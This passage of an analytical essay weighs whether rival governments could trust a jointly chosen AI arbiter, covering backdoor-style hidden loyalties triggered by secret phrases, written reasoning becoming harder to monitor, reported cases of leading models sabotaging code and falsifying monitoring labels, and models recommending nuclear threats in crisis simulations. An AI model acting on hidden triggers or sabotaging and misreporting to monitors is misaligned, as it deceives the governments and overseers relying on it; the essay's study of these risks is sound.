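| Does it treat both sides alike? | They could swap the two countries in thousands of practice cases | Whether it would behave the same way in a real case |
| Does it have a hidden loyalty? | They could find one that often affects its answers | Whether it has one that only a secret signal would activate |

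A secret signal could be a six-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ such phrases, far too many to try.

Having the weights would not solve this, because nobody can yet predict a model's behavior from them. During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on narrower practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic.

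A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. An AI arbiter's stated reasons for a ruling might therefore leave out what actually decided it. Anthropic's team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly, and these may eventually be more useful to joint inspectors than the weights or the written reasons.

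Each government could also have its own AI examine the joint one. But Anthropic's alignment blog describes cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used for monitoring AI, so the governments would have to check their own AIs too.

Supporters of an AI arbiter can fairly answer that nobody can read a human judge's mind either. An international court deals with this by having several judges from different countries, who are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw, whereas copies of one AI would all share it. The two powers could instead use a panel of three AIs, one American, one Chinese and one from elsewhere. But on Taiwan, the American and Chinese AIs would probably disagree, leaving the third to decide, so the two governments would argue over who should build it.

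### Advice, proposals and final authority

How much these doubts matter depends on what happens when the AI is wrong. A government that uses AI only for advice can ignore bad advice. The evidence supports this use in slow, technical matters, if officials ask the same question several times, in both languages and with the countries' roles swapped. Using AI for advice is riskier in a crisis, because a president with 20 minutes to respond may have no time to check the answer. In the crisis scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues, the models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

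An AI chosen by both sides could also draft proposals that either side could refuse. The Habermas Machine and the construction cases justify trying this, perhaps first in a consultative commission dealing with a disputed chip count. Bias would do less damage in a proposal than in a binding ruling, although a skewed first draft could still influence the talks.

Nothing so far supports giving an AI the final say over vital interests. If it made 1,000 rulings, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a ruinous mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 63 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the rate was no higher than 0.1 percent, the governments would need to see the AI decide about 3,000 practice cases, all closely resembling the real ones, without a ruinous mistake. Huth and Allee's catalogue of twentieth-century territorial disputes contains little more than a tenth as many cases.

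Both sides might accept binding AI rulings on small questions much sooner, as long as humans could hear appeals. For example, an AI could decide whether a broken camera at a data center counted as a breach. If it got the answer wrong, the loser might have to put up with an extra inspection.
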